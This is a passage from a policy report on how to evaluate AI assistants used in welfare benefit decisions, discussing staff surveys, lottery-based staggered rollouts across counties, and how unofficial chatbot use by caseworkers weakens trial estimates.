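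Their trial also shows why a plan needs to be complete. Grimon and Mills named six hospital outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them. The index improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), which is so close to the 5% limit that the result might not have been statistically significant if the outcomes had been combined differently. Only about 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, so the estimates for them are very uncertain.

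Trials inside one agency are cheaper than a stepped wedge and can measure precisely how a tool changes individual decisions, but they can't show the effects of reorganizing a whole agency around it. Much of the harm in Indiana came from losing the caseworkers who knew each family, and a trial that hid the software in half of the cases would not have reproduced that loss.

### What staff surveys leave out

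Pilots of general-purpose assistants often rely on what staff say about the tools. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave 3,549 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, from October 2024 to March 2025. Its evaluation (DWP, 2026) used interviews, a survey of users with 1,716 responses, and a survey of a comparison group. Staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day, and 73% reported better work, according to *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026).

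The comparison group makes this a stronger design than most. But fewer than half of the users answered, and those who liked the assistant may have been more willing to reply. The participants also worked mainly in central offices, so their answers are not evidence about benefit decisions.

A British government trial of coding assistants reported savings of 56 minutes a day. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes the trial report's warning that staff may have counted some savings twice or been too optimistic. Colorado's trial suggests that the gap between opinion and performance can be large. All eight adjudicators called the assistant useful and half thought it saved time, but measured times showed almost no saving.

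Surveys answer some questions that case reviews can't. Chai, Dsouza and colleagues (2026) are interviewing and surveying city staff in Oakland, California, during a six-month Copilot pilot. In *Adopting AI in Local Government with Privacy and Equity in Mind*, they found that worries about privacy, public records requests and losing skills kept some staff from using Copilot. An agency needs to know about such worries before a trial, because an assistant that staff avoid will appear harmless. But employees usually don't know which of their denials were wrong, so surveying them can't reveal harm to claimants.

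Horton (2026), in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*, reports that a proposed assistant to help Department for Work and Pensions caseworkers make faster and more accurate benefit decisions won £50,000 of technical support in May 2026. If the department builds the assistant, it could use a stronger evaluation design by drawing lots for the order in which benefit offices receive it.

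### Objections to a lottery

Some officials will object that a lottery withholds a useful tool from people who need it, and the delay can do harm. The 40-county plan delays the assistant by a total of 60 county-periods compared with giving it to every county in period 2. If each county decides 2,000 claims per period and the assistant prevents 2 wrongful denials per 100, the delay leads to 2,400 more wrongful denials. Holding wave 4 back until after period 5 adds 400. If the assistant instead causes 2 wrongful denials per 100, the 60 county-periods of delay prevent 2,400 wrongful denials. A state with good evidence of which is true would not need the trial. Most states also lack the trainers to start 40 counties at once, so some counties have to wait anyway, and the lottery only decides which ones.

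The opposite objection is that the trial exposes claimants to a system that may harm them. An ordinary rollout does too, but without a stopping rule or a count of the mistakes. The reviews would also help claimants directly. At the baseline rate, reviewers would find about 3,200 wrongful denials among the 40,000 cases, and the agency could then pay those claimants what it owes them. Correcting these denials would not distort the results, because the outcome is the original decision. A trial is harder to justify if the agency plans to let the assistant refuse claims without human review. The state could first run the assistant silently beside the caseworkers and compare its recommendations with their decisions, which puts no claimant at risk.

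Officials may also be reluctant to give up control of the timing, but they can keep some of it. If the governor insists that eight particular counties go first, the state can leave those out of the analysis and draw lots among the other 32. With waves of eight, the standard error rises only from 0.47 to 0.53, and the smallest detectable effect from 1.3 to 1.5 points. Drawing the lots in public makes it harder for anyone to change the order quietly. If a county starts early or late, researchers should still analyze it in the wave it drew, as Ferreira and Cermeño León did with their analysts, because otherwise the counties with the most influence would still choose their own dates.

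### Tools that staff already use

A lottery for rollout order works best when counties can't get the system before their turn. General-purpose assistants break this condition, because a caseworker can paste a claim into a public chatbot on a phone. The counties still waiting then provide a baseline of unofficial AI use rather than no AI.

Unofficial use shrinks the estimate, as hidden use of face recognition does. If the assistant adds 2 wrongful denials per 100 cases in which staff use it, and they use it for 80% of cases after the official rollout but used a similar tool for 30% before, the trial will on average find an increase of only 1 point. That is below the 1.3 points the 40-county plan can reliably detect. The state would need four times as many counties, or 160, to be as sure of finding a 1-point increase as it would be of finding a 2-point increase with 40. The estimate shrinks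 further if unofficial use spreads during the trial.

The state can survey staff anonymously about their unofficial use of chatbots before the draw that decides which counties adopt first, and repeat the survey in every period. It can also count connections to chatbot sites from office computers, though this will miss use on personal phones. Banning unofficial use in the waiting counties might make the comparison cleaner, but it would give staff who ignored the ban a reason to hide their use.

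A better approach is to use a lottery among counties to assign something the state controls, such as the assistant's access to claim files, a training course, or a rule that staff must write down their own decision before they see the assistant's. A trial of that rule would show whether it reduces wrongful denials, even if everyone already uses AI. It would not measure the total effect of general-purpose AI on benefit decisions, which no lottery among counties can measure once nearly all staff use such tools.
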